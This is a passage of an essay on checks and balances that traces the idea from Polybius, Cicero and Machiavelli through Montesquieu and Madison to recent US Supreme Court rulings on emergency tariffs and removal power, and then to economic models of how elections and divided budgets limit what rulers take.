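Cicero wrote *De re publica* in the 50s BC, when the Republic was close to collapse. He drew on Polybius but, as Walbank shows, changed how the mixture worked. In Cicero's version, all three elements had been present since the time of the kings, but in the wrong proportions. Good proportions produced harmony under the guidance of the leading men, and the elements no longer had to check each other. Cicero was one of the leading men himself, and his version offers little protection if they abuse their power.

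In the early sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli, a former official of the Florentine republic, repeated Polybius's cycle of governments almost stage by stage in his *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, including the spoiled heirs. Márquez notes that it is unclear how Machiavelli knew the cycle, because he could not read Greek and nobody had yet translated Polybius's Book VI. Machiavelli added that few states complete the cycle more than once, since a weakened state usually falls to a better-governed neighbour.

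Machiavelli held that anyone who founds a state must assume that all men are bad and will act badly whenever they are free to. His evidence was the behaviour of the Roman nobles after the expulsion of the Tarquins, Rome's last royal family. While the Tarquins lived, the nobles treated the common people kindly, because they feared that people they mistreated might side with the exiles. As soon as the Tarquins were dead, the nobles began to insult and injure the people. The Romans then created the tribunes to restrain the nobles, as fear of the Tarquins had done.

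Machiavelli wrote that "men never behave well unless compelled", and that if their malice stays hidden for a while, there must be some secret cause. He seems to have meant this literally, and so went further than Hume, who offered his maxim about knaves only as a precaution. No evidence could count against Machiavelli's claim in this form, because any good behaviour can be put down to a hidden cause. The example of the Tarquins supports the narrower and more useful claim that good conduct under one set of pressures is poor evidence of how the same people will behave once those pressures are gone.

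Machiavelli also rejected the common view that quarrels between nobles and commons had weakened Rome. He argued that all laws favourable to liberty come from this conflict. When the Roman people wanted a law, they shouted against the Senate, shut their shops, left the city or refused to enlist, and the Senate had to give them part of what they asked. By his count, more than three hundred years of quarrels sent only eight or ten citizens into exile and led to very few executions. The count relies on Livy, who wrote centuries after the early disputes, but it suggests that a constitution can allow open conflict without much violence.

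Machiavelli then considered whether nobles or commons made better guardians of liberty. He argued that the commons have less reason to misuse the role, because they want only to avoid being dominated, while the nobles want to dominate. He conceded that Sparta and Venice, which entrusted liberty to the nobles, kept it longer than Rome did. But he still thought that people who fear losing power usually cause more disorder than people who seek it, because they already have the means to act and never feel secure unless they are gaining more.

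Machiavelli thought Rome could have avoided the quarrels between its nobles and commons only by keeping the commons out of its armies, as Venice did, or by closing its borders to newcomers, as Sparta did. Either course would have kept it from becoming a great power. He argued that a people numerous and warlike enough to win an empire will not always do what its government wants. He advised a founder who planned to expand to follow Rome and accept the tumult.

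### How the Roman balance failed

Machiavelli thought that the disputes overthrew Roman freedom in the time of the Gracchi, two brothers who served as tribunes. In 133 BC the elder, Tiberius, proposed to redistribute public land. When a fellow tribune vetoed the bill, Tiberius persuaded the assembly to vote that tribune out of office. Tiberius also proposed to use the treasure that the king of Pergamum had left to Rome, although the Senate normally controlled money and foreign affairs. A group of senators and their followers beat Tiberius to death.

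Polybius had written that tribunes must always act as the people decree, which leaves unclear what should happen if a tribune blocks something the people want. The Romans had relied on custom to avoid such conflicts. Once one side ignored custom, the other had a reason to do the same, and there was no arbiter either side would accept.

The restraint on military commanders failed for a different reason. In Polybius's account, a consul depended on the Senate because it supplied his army. From the end of the second century BC, generals increasingly recruited poor men with no farms to return to. These soldiers looked to their commander for plunder and, after discharge, for land. In 88 BC the assembly transferred command of a profitable eastern war from the consul Sulla to his rival Marius, and Sulla's soldiers marched on Rome with him to get it back.

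Julius Caesar led his army into Italy in 49 BC, in defiance of the Senate. He later became dictator for life, although custom limited this emergency office to six months. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic* (1996 translation), a chapter of the *Discourses*, Machiavelli blamed powers that citizens seize without a free vote, not the office of dictator.

The Senate still formally controlled the treasury, and the people still elected consuls. But the soldiers had come to need their general more than they needed the Senate, so the power to withhold supplies no longer restrained him. Polybius had listed the consul's dependence on the Senate for supplies as a weakness, without considering that it might end. His theory attributed decay to the luxury and ambition of later generations, and paid little attention to whom soldiers relied on.

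Walbank calls it superficial and misleading to compare the decline Polybius predicted with the actual end of the Republic, because Polybius took his ending from Greek theory and not from close study of what was happening in Rome. There are similarities, since ambitious tribunes did exploit popular grievances, and a crowd burned down the senate-house during the street fighting of the 50s BC. But Machiavelli's dilemma fits the collapse better. Rome had armed its commons in order to grow, and Marius, Sulla and Caesar used armed men from the same class to fight over the state.

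### Balancing classes and dividing functions

Márquez points out that the ancient mixed constitution shared power among social groups, whereas the modern separation of powers divides the tasks of government. Readers often treat the first as an early form of the second. At Rome, each element of the constitution performed several tasks. The Senate managed money, conducted diplomacy and investigated crimes, while the people passed laws, chose officials and tried capital cases. A country can also separate its legislature, executive and judiciary completely and still fill all three from one class.

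John Adams, the American statesman, thought Sparta and Rome had not gone far enough. He held that three orders could balance each other only if each was independent in its own department and had a veto. Thomas Hobbes thought the whole idea was a mistake, because a government divided this way was really three factions. Rome in the first century BC gives Hobbes some support, though the factions had governed together for several centuries before that.

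A balance of classes relies on strength that the groups have whatever the law says, such as numbers, wealth or the ability to refuse military service. A ruler therefore cannot easily abolish the balance by decree, but it can fail without any change in the law if one group gains strength or another loses it. A division of functions can suit a society without nobles or any other fixed order, but its officeholders may have no strength beyond what the rules give them and what other people are prepared to do to uphold those rules.

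## Separated powers and the means each branch has to resist the others

### From classes to tasks

In 1642 Charles I could still describe England as having a mixed constitution of king, Lords and Commons. By the spring of 1649 his opponents had executed him and abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. The Commons then made the laws, governed through committees and sometimes acted as a court. In 1652 they fined and banished John Lilburne, a leader of the radical Leveller movement, without a trial before a judge and jury. Because no king or House of Lords remained to balance the Commons, some of their critics called for these tasks to be divided.

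The English journalist Marchamont Nedham warned in *The Excellencie of a Free State* (1656) that if lawmakers also administer the law, a person they treat unjustly has nobody to appeal to.

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke warned that people who both make and execute the laws might be tempted to exempt themselves from them. He preferred an assembly that passes its laws, disperses and then has to live under them, while a separate, permanent executive enforces them. But Locke did not treat judging as a separate power, and he let the executive act without legal authority, or even against the law, when the public good required it. If a king abused this discretion, the people could only "appeal to heaven", which meant taking up arms.

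The French judge Montesquieu looked for a way to curb abuses of power without rebellion. In Book XI, chapter 4 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that everyone who has power tends to abuse it until he meets a limit. He concluded that a government must be arranged so that power checks power.

In book 11, chapter 6 of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu gave a somewhat idealised account of how England separated its powers. He argued that someone who both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law has arbitrary power over people's lives, and one who also commands the executive has the power to oppress them. In his account, the separate bodies could also restrain each other. The king could reject bills but not write them, and the legislature could examine how ministers had carried out its laws and vote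 taxes one year at a time.

This scheme kept much of the older balance of classes, since the nobles and the commons each had their own chamber. Montesquieu thought this balance mattered. He considered Venice's separate bodies for lawmaking, execution and judging almost a single power because nobles filled all of them. The Americans who wrote a constitution in 1787 had no king or hereditary nobility, so they needed to give officeholders some other reason to resist each other.

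### Madison's two steps

Opponents of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed the branches' powers. The president could veto laws, and the Senate would approve his appointments and try impeachments. Under a strict separation, no branch would take part in another's work.

James Madison defended the overlap in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays in favour of the Constitution. In No. 47 he pointed out that the English king whom Montesquieu admired had a veto too. He argued that Montesquieu had objected only to one branch holding the *whole* power of another. Madison agreed that it was tyranny for the same people to hold all three powers, even if voters had elected them.

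Madison first argued, in Federalist No. 48, that written limits are not enough to keep the branches separate. Virginia's constitution required three separate branches, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which reviewed the state's government, found similar violations there.

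Madison also doubted that outsiders could keep the branches within their limits. Jefferson had proposed calling a convention whenever two of the three branches asked for one. Madison objected in No. 49 that frequent conventions would weaken respect for the constitution, and that legislators, who were numerous and well known locally, would usually win the argument. Periodic reviews had worked badly in Pennsylvania. Madison noted in No. 50 that leading members of the state's Council of Censors had been active in the government whose conduct they were judging, and that the same men had opposed each other on every question, even unrelated ones.

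Madison's second step, in No. 51, was to rely on the branches themselves. He wanted to give the members of each branch both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. An officeholder's interest, he wrote, "must be connected with the constitutional rights of the place". A senator who enjoys influence over trade policy, for example, loses some of it if the president takes that policy over, so he should object even if he likes what the president is doing. This answers Farrant and Paganelli's question about who would enforce a rule against a knave, since another knave would do so to protect his own power.

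Madison wanted the powers to overlap because branches with no part in each other's work would have no lawful way to stop an abuse. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to divide it into two houses and strengthen the president with a veto. Judges would owe their posts to the president and the Senate, but he thought life tenure would soon stop them from feeling dependent on either.

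### The checks on an emergency tariff

Early in 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He then set tariffs on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. After two increases on consecutive days, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the 1977 act did not give that power to the president. Because he had lacked authority for these tariffs from the start, they are a good test of the main American checks.

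The president can veto bills, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. Madison wanted the veto to protect a weak executive. But it also protects what a president does under an existing law, because Congress must pass a bill to stop him and he can veto that bill. If everyone votes, he needs only 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives to sustain the veto.

Under the original National Emergencies Act of 1976, the two houses of Congress could end an emergency without the president's signature. Congress had enacted nearly 300 such "legislative vetoes" in 50 years when the Supreme Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch described the result as a ratchet, since Congress can give power away by a simple majority but may need a two-thirds majority to get it back.

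A second chamber can block a bill that the first has passed, although it is less likely to do so if the same party controls both. A second chamber may help the president when Congress wants to reverse an executive order, since both chambers have to agree. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency used to justify tariffs on Canada, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. House leaders did not have to hold a vote, because the Republican majority there had already adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count towards the deadline for one.

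Congress also controls the budget, which Madison called the "most complete and effectual weapon" available to the people's representatives. It can stop anything that costs money by refusing to fund it. This power fails if a president spends without permission or refuses to spend what Congress has voted. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. Tariffs are harder to stop this way because they bring money in. Congress could have forbidden customs officers to spend anything on collecting them, but only through a bill that the president was willing to sign.

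The Senate's power over appointments works earlier, by keeping unsuitable people out of senior posts. A president can often get around a refusal by using acting officials. The check did little to restrain the tariffs, because the government already had customs officers at the ports to collect them.

Impeachment can remove the person who gave an order, but it leaves the order in place. A simple majority of the House can bring charges, but conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 loyal senators can also protect a president from removal. The Senate has tried three presidents, one of them twice, and convicted none. The most bipartisan vote to convict came in 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, when seven Republicans joined all 50 members of the Democratic caucus in voting to convict Trump but fell ten votes short.

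Under federalism the states keep their own police, courts and taxes, and the federal government cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. A state can therefore make a federal policy harder to carry out by declining to help, though the federal government can pressure it by attaching conditions to grants. States cannot obstruct tariffs this way because the federal government collects them without state help, but they can sue, as twelve states did.

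Judicial review is the power of courts to set aside unlawful acts of government. Courts cannot start a case themselves, so somebody with a concrete loss has to bring one. The twelve states and five small businesses challenged the tariffs in the Court of International Trade and won. The appeals court agreed with them but left the tariffs in place while the government appealed, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. Two other businesses, whose suit gave the Supreme Court case its name, won in a different court, but the justices ruled that they had sued in the wrong court.

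The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026, ten months after the five businesses had sued, that the 1977 act did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. No president had previously read the act as allowing tariffs, and reading a power to tax into it would also have let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett added that a president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear authority from Congress. The three liberal justices thought the ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case.

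By then importers had paid over $130 billion in tariffs according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and over $200 billion according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. The justices gave no guidance on refunds. Within hours the president imposed replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written in dissent that other statutes might support most of the tariffs. But section 122 limits such tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days, so the ruling restricted the president's tariff policy without ending it.

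Madison expected rival officeholders to resist because their own power was at stake. In this case, much of the resistance came from businesses that did not want to pay. Their motive was reliable, but it would be missing if an unlawful order did only a little harm to each person, or if it harmed people who were afraid to sue.

### Who may fire the officials

A president who can dismiss officials at will has strong influence over how they use their powers. From 1887 onwards, Congress gave many regulatory powers to commissions whose members served fixed terms, and it often allowed the president to remove them only for a stated cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. The law allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March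 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any of the three grounds in the law.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, again by six votes to three, that the restriction on firing FTC commissioners violated the separation of powers. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Court had unanimously upheld the same restriction against Franklin Roosevelt.

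Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs officials to help him exercise it. Because those officials use the president's power, Roberts argued, he must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, voters could not fairly hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts drew on a debate at the Constitutional Convention, where Edmund Randolph called a single executive "the foetus of monarchy" and James Wilson answered that it was the best safeguard against tyranny. Alexander Hamilton later argued that a group of executives could conceal their mistakes by blaming each other.

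Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, replied that the Constitution does not mention the president removing such officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the 1935 decision. Both sides cited Madison, who in 1789 had described a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president and from him to the community. That same year, Madison also said that the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial, should perhaps not serve at the executive's pleasure. Roberts answered that Madison's proposal for the Comptroller had still let the president remove him.

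Both opinions offer a safeguard against abuse. Roberts wanted voters to know whom to blame, while Sotomayor wanted to keep some decisions out of one person's hands. Blame works best against abuses that voters can see and punish at the next election. It works less well against a president who will not run again, or who can use the agencies to influence what voters hear or how they vote.

Gorsuch joined the majority but shared part of this worry. Many commissions write binding rules, enforce them and judge disputes under them, and Congress may have given them so much power only because it thought the president would not control them, as he now can. A company that survived an investigation by the communications regulator could next face a new FTC rule, then a hearing before a workplace safety agency. Gorsuch wanted the courts to return the lawmaking to Congress and the judging to independent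 judges. Until that happens, the ruling gives the president control over a combination of powers that Montesquieu would have wanted to separate. A drafter planning for a bad ruler should find this more alarming than unclear responsibility, although this argument about design does not settle what the US Constitution requires.

On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the justices upheld the governors' protection by five votes to four. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Cook was entitled to notice of the reason and a chance to answer, but received neither. She keeps her post while the case continues. Semafor's *Supreme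 Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that the majority did not fully define "cause", so a president could try again with better procedure.

The majority in *Slaughter* did not decide whether the president has direct control over lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was broad enough to give the president such control over virtually all federal employees.

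The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out some options Congress still has. Congress could take powers back from the commissions, or require a supermajority of commissioners to approve each action, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other party. The supermajority rule would do little by itself if the president could fire the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, as he did at the FTC. A quorum rule would help, because the commission could not act until the Senate had confirmed enough members, but a dispute over nominations could then shut the agency down. Congress would have to enact any of these rules over a likely veto.

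### Party loyalty and loyalty to the branch

Madison relied on officeholders caring about the power of their own branch. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that members of Congress care more about being re-elected and seeing their policies succeed, both of which depend heavily on their party. If the president belongs to the same party, his success helps them, and they may lose their seats if they defend Congress against him. If he belongs to the other party, they have strong reasons to investigate and obstruct him. Levinson and Pildes concluded that the United States has two systems of government, a competitive one when the parties divide control of the branches and a more cooperative one when a single party controls them.

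Madison argued against trusting Pennsylvania's Council of Censors with the boundaries between the branches, partly because its members had divided by party on every question. In his next essay, he relied on officeholders' ambition to defend those boundaries, without explaining why party loyalty would interfere less there.

Party also changes how the two-thirds rules work. One united party with a little over a third of the Senate can block a measure that needs a two-thirds vote there, even if every other senator supports it. In 2025, the House refused to let the tariff deadline run, which fits Levinson and Pildes's account well. Representatives gave up a chance to defend one of Congress's oldest powers, at the request of leaders who shared the president's party.

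The political scientist David Mayhew had already found some contrary evidence. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), he counted major laws and well-publicised congressional investigations from 1946 to 1990 and found that divided control made little difference to either. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) later studied a wider range of investigations and found that divided government did produce more, and more intense, ones. Mayhew's period was also unusual because both parties had large liberal and conservative wings, so a president could not count on his own party as he often can now.

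The courts offer better evidence for Madison's theory. Gorsuch and Barrett, both Trump appointees, voted against his tariffs. Kavanaugh, another Trump appointee, joined Roberts and the three liberals to keep Cook in office. In *Slaughter*, however, the justices divided exactly by the party of the president who had appointed them. Three cases prove little, but they are consistent with Madison's view that life tenure weakens judges' dependence on whoever appointed them. They do not support his theory for Congress, whose members lack life tenure and must win their party's primaries.

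If party is the main source of rivalry, a constitution can give some powers directly to the opposition. In Germany, a quarter of the lower house's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, so the majority cannot decline to investigate its own government. Limits on how many members of an American commission could come from one party served a similar purpose by giving people from the other party seats and access to the files, but after *Slaughter* the president can fire them.

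### Governments that join the powers together

Most parliamentary systems do not try to set the legislature against the executive. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot described the near-complete fusion of the two as the secret of Britain's success. The prime minister leads the majority in the House of Commons and normally gets bills through it. That majority can also remove the government at any time by a simple vote, without proving that anybody broke the law.

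Party loyalty is therefore part of the design. Governing MPs usually support their leader, but they also have a reason to replace one who threatens their seats. In July 2022 more than fifty ministers and aides resigned from Boris Johnson's government within a few days, and he gave up the leadership, although he had won a large majority less than three years earlier. Republicans in Congress could remove a Republican president and still keep the White House, since the vice president would take over. But they would need grounds for impeachment and the votes of many Democrats, and they would have to be willing to remove a president whom voters had chosen for that office.

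Parliamentary countries add other checks. The opposition questions ministers in public, a permanent civil service carries out policy, and independent courts can rule against the government. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament, which sat again the next day.

Separation of powers is a much weaker protection against a leader whose party stays loyal. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's alliance won just over half of the party-list vote and two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution on its own. A year later it adopted a new one with only its own members' votes. Hungary's constitutional court could strike down laws, but the same majority could change how the court's judges were chosen and what they could review.

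## When elections and divided budgets limit what rulers can take

Madison wrote that the primary control on a government is its dependence on the people, and he treated the rivalry between its branches as an extra precaution. Voters can dismiss a ruler who takes too much, but only after he has taken it, and his successor may be no better. Economists and political scientists have used simple models to work out how much the threat of dismissal can restrain rulers.

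### The bargain between voters and a ruler

The standard model goes back to Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973). In a simplified version, the most a ruler can take from office in one term is 1. If he takes it all, voters dismiss him at the next election and he gets nothing more. If he takes only a smaller amount, r, they re-elect him, and he can take r again in every later term.

The ruler would rather have money now than later. His discount factor, d, is the value he puts today on receiving 1 in the next term. If he keeps to the smaller amount indefinitely, it is worth this much to him today:

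r + dr + d²r + … = r/(1 − d)

A ruler who takes r each term gains from restraint only if r/(1 − d) is at least 1, so voters have to let him take at least 1 − d each term.

A patient ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 will settle for rents of 0.1 a term, while an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5 will demand at least 0.5. Stricter limits can backfire. If voters allowed the patient ruler only 0.05 a term, restraint would be worth only 0.5 to him, and he would take everything and leave. A challenger could promise to take less, but he would face the same choice once in office, so voters in Barro's model ignore promises.

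The discount factor also has to include the ruler's chance of still being in office. Suppose a ruler values the next term at 0.9 of this one but has only an even chance of re-election however well he behaves, perhaps because of a recession. His effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and voters have to tolerate rents of 0.55. A ruler who is sure to lose has no reason to limit what he takes. The bargain therefore also breaks down in a ruler's last term, which is a problem for any constitution with term limits.

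In Barro's full version, the ruler makes money by overpaying government contractors and collecting part of the excess, so he spends more than the public wants. A higher official salary helps because it gives him more to lose. With a discount factor of 0.9, a salary 0.05 above what he could earn elsewhere reduces the rents he needs from 0.1 to 0.055. Voters then pay slightly more in salary and rents combined, but they can still be better off, because each dollar he gets through an inflated contract costs taxpayers more than a dollar.

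Shorter terms also limit what rulers take, because voters can punish them sooner. If a ruler discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and earns the same official pay as he would elsewhere, voters have to let him take about 18 per cent of the maximum he could take with four-year terms, but under 10 per cent with two-year terms. But elections cost money and take time. Barro roughly estimated that the best term length for American state and local government was two to three years, assuming that an election costs about $5 per active voter.

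### What voters can see, and how they divide

In Barro's model, voters know exactly what the ruler has done. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, instead models voters who see only results, which are the ruler's effort multiplied by conditions outside his control, such as the state of the world economy. The ruler knows these conditions before he decides how hard to work, but voters do not, so they set a standard for results in advance and re-elect him if he meets it.

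Suppose that conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that keeping office is worth 0.8 units of effort to the ruler. The best fixed standard is then a result of 0.4. In perfect conditions he can meet it with an effort of 0.4, so he comes out 0.4 ahead. When conditions are at 0.5, he needs the full 0.8. If they are any worse, meeting the standard would take more effort than the office is worth to him, so he does nothing and accepts defeat. Voters therefore dismiss their ruler half the time, although his successor will be just like him.

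However, Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a flaw in Ferejohn's analysis. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on his paper of the same name, they showed that voters do better with a standard that becomes more lenient over time than with a fixed one. The prospect of an easier standard later makes office more valuable to the ruler now, so he puts in more effort early on.

Losing office is also a weaker punishment if the loser can expect to return. Where two parties alternate, the loser returns as soon as its rival fails. Ferejohn found that this gives voters less control than they have in a system of many parties, where a defeated party has little chance of regaining office soon. Voters can recover some of that control by punishing individual politicians, refusing ever to re-elect anyone who governed during a bad period.

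Disagreement among voters weakens their control over the ruler far more. If three voters each care only about their own share of what the government provides, the ruler needs just two votes, so he satisfies the two who ask for least and ignores the third. The third voter would rather have a little than nothing, so he lowers his demand to get into the majority. The others then have to lower theirs. In Ferejohn's model this continues until nobody asks for anything, and the ruler can do as he likes.

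Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the ruler by a measure of how the whole country is doing. They would then have as much control over the ruler as if they all had the same interests. But they would first have to agree on the measure, and the ruler would have an incentive to offer some of them favours to abandon it.

Voters also might not carry out their threat to dismiss a ruler who behaves badly. In these models they lose nothing by doing so, because his replacement is exactly like him. Real candidates differ, and critics argue that sensible voters will choose whoever seems likely to serve them better, whatever the incumbent did last term. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) reply that voters can punish bad behaviour and choose good people at the same time, if politicians differ in whether they are open to temptation. A bad term is then evidence that the incumbent gives in to temptation,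 so voters who only want a better ruler will dismiss him anyway.

### Two bodies drawing on one budget

Elections still leave rulers with some rents. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue that dividing power reduces these rents further only under suitable checks and balances, and that without such checks it can make matters worse. In an earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), they call this danger a "common pool" problem, which arises when several people can draw on the same account.

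The bargain from Barro's model shows how this could happen. If the executive and the legislature can each draw on the budget without the other's consent, and each could seize whatever the other leaves, voters have to give both a reason to hold back. With a discount factor d of 0.9, each body needs (1 − d)/(2 − d), or about 0.09, a term, so together they take 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a single ruler.

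Persson and his co-authors therefore recommend giving the two bodies conflicting interests while requiring them to agree on policy. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, borrow this idea from them and turn it into a short budget procedure:

1. The executive sets the total rents that the two bodies may take between them, anywhere from zero to a fixed maximum.
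2. The legislature decides how much of that total to keep.
3. The executive can take no more than what remains.

The executive sets the total and the legislature then divides it, so the legislature will keep all of it. The executive can foresee that it will get nothing whatever the total is, and it dislikes seeing the legislature enrich itself, so it sets the total at zero. This result doesn't require either body to be honest. If the legislature controlled both the total and the division, it would choose the maximum and keep it.

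Forteza and Pereyra assume that each body dislikes the other's rents. Persson and his colleagues describe how voters can create that dislike by aligning the weaker body's interests with their own. In this procedure the weaker body is the executive, which has less say over how the money is divided. If voters dismiss an executive that allows high rents, it has a good reason to keep the total down, provided that the salary or prestige of office makes another term worth having. Persson and his colleagues also find that separated powers can help voters get information. This makes sense because an official who gets no share of the rents has less reason to help conceal them.

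The procedure fails if the two bodies collude. The legislature could promise the executive half of the rents in return for a high total. If they dealt with each other only once, the executive should not believe this promise, because the legislature could keep everything once the total was fixed. But if the same people deal with each other every year, or belong to the same party, the legislature has a reason to keep its word. Levinson and Pildes found a similar problem in Congress. The 1996 paper warns that preventing such collusion in parliamentary systems requires carefully designed rules for appointing governments.

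Conflict between the two bodies also has drawbacks. In *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), Persson, Roland and Tabellini compared a presidential system with a parliamentary one. Their parliamentary system had more waste and directed more money to the majority's supporters, but it came closer to providing enough public goods, such as roads or defence. A voter who cares only about limiting rents would therefore choose the presidential system, but the choice is harder for a voter who also values public goods.

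Grossman and Helpman (2006), in *Separation of Powers and the Budget Process*, studied a related trade-off. In their model, the executive learns which projects are productive before it spends the money, but the legislature has to write the budget without knowing. This is a reason to let the executive choose the projects. But the two serve different constituents, so the legislature may prefer to cap total spending or earmark funds for particular projects. These limits stop the executive from favouring its own supporters, but they may also send money to less productive projects.

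### Why voters sometimes vote to remove checks

Voters have sometimes supported weakening checks on their rulers, which is puzzling if checks reduce rents. In Venezuela in 1999, under Hugo Chávez, 72 per cent supported a new constitution that reduced the legislature to one chamber and moved some of its powers to the president. Rafael Correa won a similar vote in Ecuador in 2008 with 64 per cent, and Evo Morales won one in Bolivia in 2009 with 61 per cent.

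Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that voters who remove checks on a president may be acting rationally. Checks reduce the rents a politician can take from office, which makes him cheaper to bribe. Where a rich and well-organised elite can buy influence, poorer voters may prefer to let the president enrich himself so that he becomes too expensive for the elite to bribe.

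In a made-up example, a president's satisfaction from money is the square root of the amount, so extra money means less to him the more he has. He has promised to redistribute 12 units of wealth from the rich to the poor, and breaking the promise would lower his satisfaction by 2 units. Under checks he has no rents, so a bribe of 4 units is enough to make up for that loss, since the square root of 4 is 2. The rich are better off paying the bribe because it saves them 12 units.

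Without checks, the president takes 9 in rents, which gives him a satisfaction of 3. A bribe now has to raise that to 5, which requires 25 in all, so the bribe has to be 16. The rich will not pay 16 to save 12, so the redistribution goes ahead. Even if the poor bear the whole cost of the president's rents, they gain 12 and lose 9. But if he could take 15 in rents, they would be better off keeping the checks and losing the redistribution.

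Checks are therefore less likely to survive where the elite is well organised and where inequality makes redistribution more valuable to the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues support this with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela and a Latin American survey of voters' attitudes. Forteza and Pereyra agree that the theory fits left-wing presidents but point out that it fits the 1990s less well. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina changed the membership of their supreme courts to gain control over them, and both had popular support. The elites also wanted their pro-market programmes, so they had no reason to pay to block them.

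Forteza and Pereyra propose a simpler explanation, in which voters give up checks because they believe the legislature or the courts are blocking a necessary reform. Suppose a wrong policy would reduce voters' welfare by 1 and the president's extra rents would reduce it by 0.2. Voters should then grant him special powers only if they think the reform is more than 60 per cent likely to be right. At 60 per cent, the reform has a 0.6 chance of being right and a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and the difference of 0.2 equals the loss from the rents.

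A president has a reason to exaggerate the need for reform. If voters know that he would demand special powers in any case, they learn nothing from his demand, but they may still agree if they already thought the reform was likely to be right. Forteza and Pereyra's account has the advantage of covering both left-wing and right-wing presidents, but it relies on the assumption that the legislature always prefers the status quo. Voting figures alone cannot show which account is correct, because a voter who feared bribery and one who was tired of deadlock would have cast the same vote.

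### What these models take for granted

The models of Barro, of Persson and colleagues and of Acemoglu and colleagues all require that voters observe enough to judge their rulers, that elections take place and that losers leave office. If these conditions become less reliable, so that a ruler who takes everything loses office only with probability m, the rents that voters have to tolerate in the simple bargain rise from 1 − d to (1 − d)/(1 − d(1 − m)).

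| Chance that taking everything costs the ruler his office | Rents with d = 0.9 | Rents with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A ruler who steals loses office only if voters notice the theft, a fair election follows, and the ruler leaves after losing it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is only 51 per cent, which raises a patient ruler's rents from 0.1 to almost 0.18.

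Voters who cannot tell what their ruler has taken may also dismiss honest rulers by mistake, which gives rulers less reason to be honest. Divided power can reduce this problem, but only if the two bodies have not agreed to share what they take. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument for removing checks would also be weaker if voters could reliably detect a bribe and punish it at the next election, because they would then have less reason to pay a president to refuse it.

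A ruler who can stay in office after losing an election can ignore voters, however well informed they are. These models do not explain why defeated rulers leave office. That depends on what soldiers, officials and the winner's supporters would do if a defeated ruler refused to leave.

Barro assumed that incumbents have no control over when elections take place or who may stand. If they can cancel or rig elections, the budget procedure limits rents much less, because the executive no longer risks anything by agreeing to share them with the legislature. The danger is greatest for voters who have removed checks on the president in return for redistribution or reform. They accept a known level of rents because they expect to be able to vote him out later. But courts and legislatures also protect elections, so voters who weaken them make it easier for the president to take more, or to keep his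 powers after he has stopped delivering what he promised.

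## Rotation in office and term limits

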